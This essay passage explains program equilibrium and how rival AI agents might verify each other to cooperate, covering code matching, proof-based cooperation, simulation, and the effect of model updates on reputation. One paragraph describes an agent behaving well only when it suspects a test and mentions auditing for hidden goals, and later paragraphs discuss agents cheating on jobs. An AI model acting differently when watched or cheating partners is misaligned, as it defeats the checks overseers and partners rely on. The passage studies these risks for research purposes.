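If agents can inspect each other before they act, they may be able to cooperate even without later rounds in which to punish cheating. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

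Suppose North and South will deal with each other only once. Each earns 10 if both comply and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. In an ordinary game, both defect, because defecting pays 4 more whatever the other does. Now suppose each submits this program:

- If the other program's text is identical to this one, comply.
- Otherwise, defect.

Both programs find a match, so North and South earn 10 each. If South submits anything else, North's program defects and South can earn at most 6. South earns less by cheating, even though there is no next round, because North's program responds at the same time as the breach.

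This program is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. If South adds a blank line or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both companies earn 6. Two companies that write their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate, even if they had the same intentions.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that rely on proofs instead. North's program looks for a proof that South's program will comply with it, and complies only if it finds one. South's does the same. Both programs comply, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs comply. If X were provable, both programs would find the proof and comply, so X would be true.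 The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove X, and both programs find the proof and comply.

The two programs can have different code. If the other program always defects, there is no proof that it will comply, so North's program defects too. The original argument assumed unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch later extended it to programs with limited time, provided the limit is high enough.

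Another approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does. But then each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that this can be avoided if each program has a small probability, say 5 percent, of simply complying, and otherwise simulates the other and copies the result. The chain of simulations then stops after 20 program runs on average. The last program in the chain complies and each of the others copies it, so North and South always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 14 with a probability of 5 percent and 6 otherwise, an average of 6.4, which is well below 10.

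This method doesn't extend easily to four developers. Each program would have to simulate three others, so every run would start 2.85 more on average, and the simulations might never stop. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since developed versions for larger groups. These versions can sustain more kinds of cooperation if the programs share a source of random numbers.

### Why a model's weights are harder to read

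A short program's code can be enough to prove what the program will do. A neural network's weights also determine its response to a given input, apart from any randomness when it runs, but nobody can yet use the weights to work out how a large model will act in every situation. Today's agents therefore can't use proof-based cooperation. Matching fingerprints would work for two agents that use the same downloadable model with the same instructions, but not for models that rivals train separately.

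Simulation is more practical, but it works less well on real AI agents than in theory. In Oesterheld's game, a simulated program receives exactly the same information as the real one, so it can't behave well only in simulations. A real agent may notice that a staged negotiation lacks recent news or working payment systems, and comply only when it suspects a test. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that looking inside the model can help uncover this, but finding one hidden goal doesn't rule out others.

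Developers also have good reason not to show their weights to rivals, who could copy them. A data centre that both sides trust could run the two agents together and reveal only their choices, like the verified centre that researchers have proposed for rival states. This would protect the models, but it would not make them easier to understand.

### A model update is a change of member

When a developer makes a major update to the model behind its agent, the other coalition members should treat it as if one member had left and a new one had joined. The update may change everything that determines the agent's actions overnight, even though the agent keeps its name. A change of managers at a company is less drastic because much of the staff, equipment and reputation stays the same.

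Suppose South's agent has passed 500 random checks without a failure. If its behavior is steady, the other members can be 95 percent confident that it cheats on fewer than 0.6 percent of jobs. After an update, those checks apply to the old model. If the new model passes 20 checks without a failure, the others can be 95 percent confident only that it cheats on fewer than about 14 percent of jobs.

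Reputation systems aren't designed for agents that keep their identity when their underlying model changes. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that misbehaves and then either keeps its identity, with a lower score, or returns under a new one and loses both its score and the length of its record. An updated agent keeps both, even though a different model earned them. This is the reverse of the false-name problem in open networks, where the same cheat returns under a new name. If each new job counts for 5 percent of the score, an updated agent that cheats every time still has more than half its old score after 13 jobs.

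More detailed records of past behavior help only while an agent runs on the same model, because they can't show what a new model will do under the old name. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, agents that meet changing partners can see a partner's past moves and the records of the agents that partner played against. The added records could help distinguish an agent that cheated an honest partner from one that punished a cheat.

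The members could give an agent's new version the same situations the old version faced and compare the two versions' choices. Pham and colleagues used this kind of replay to test whether the story around the race changed a model's behaviour. At single recorded moments, the largest difference between two versions of the story was 16.7 percentage points. In complete races, where each choice affected the next, the difference reached 34 points, even though all the first-round choices were the same. A coalition that compares only single decisions could therefore underestimate how much an update will change an agent's behaviour.

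The members must also decide which changes count as an update. New instructions can alter behaviour as much as a new model can, as the experiment with cautious and risk-loving executives showed. But if an agent had to start over after every small change, operators might delay urgent security fixes. One option is to let operators make small repairs immediately and have the other members check them afterwards. For larger changes, the old version would keep working while the new one was tested.

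Penalties should stay with the operator across model versions. If the four developers ban only the version that cheated, South can return with its next release and lose very little. If South's stake covers every version it runs, the penalty still applies after an update, and South has a reason to test the new model before the others do.
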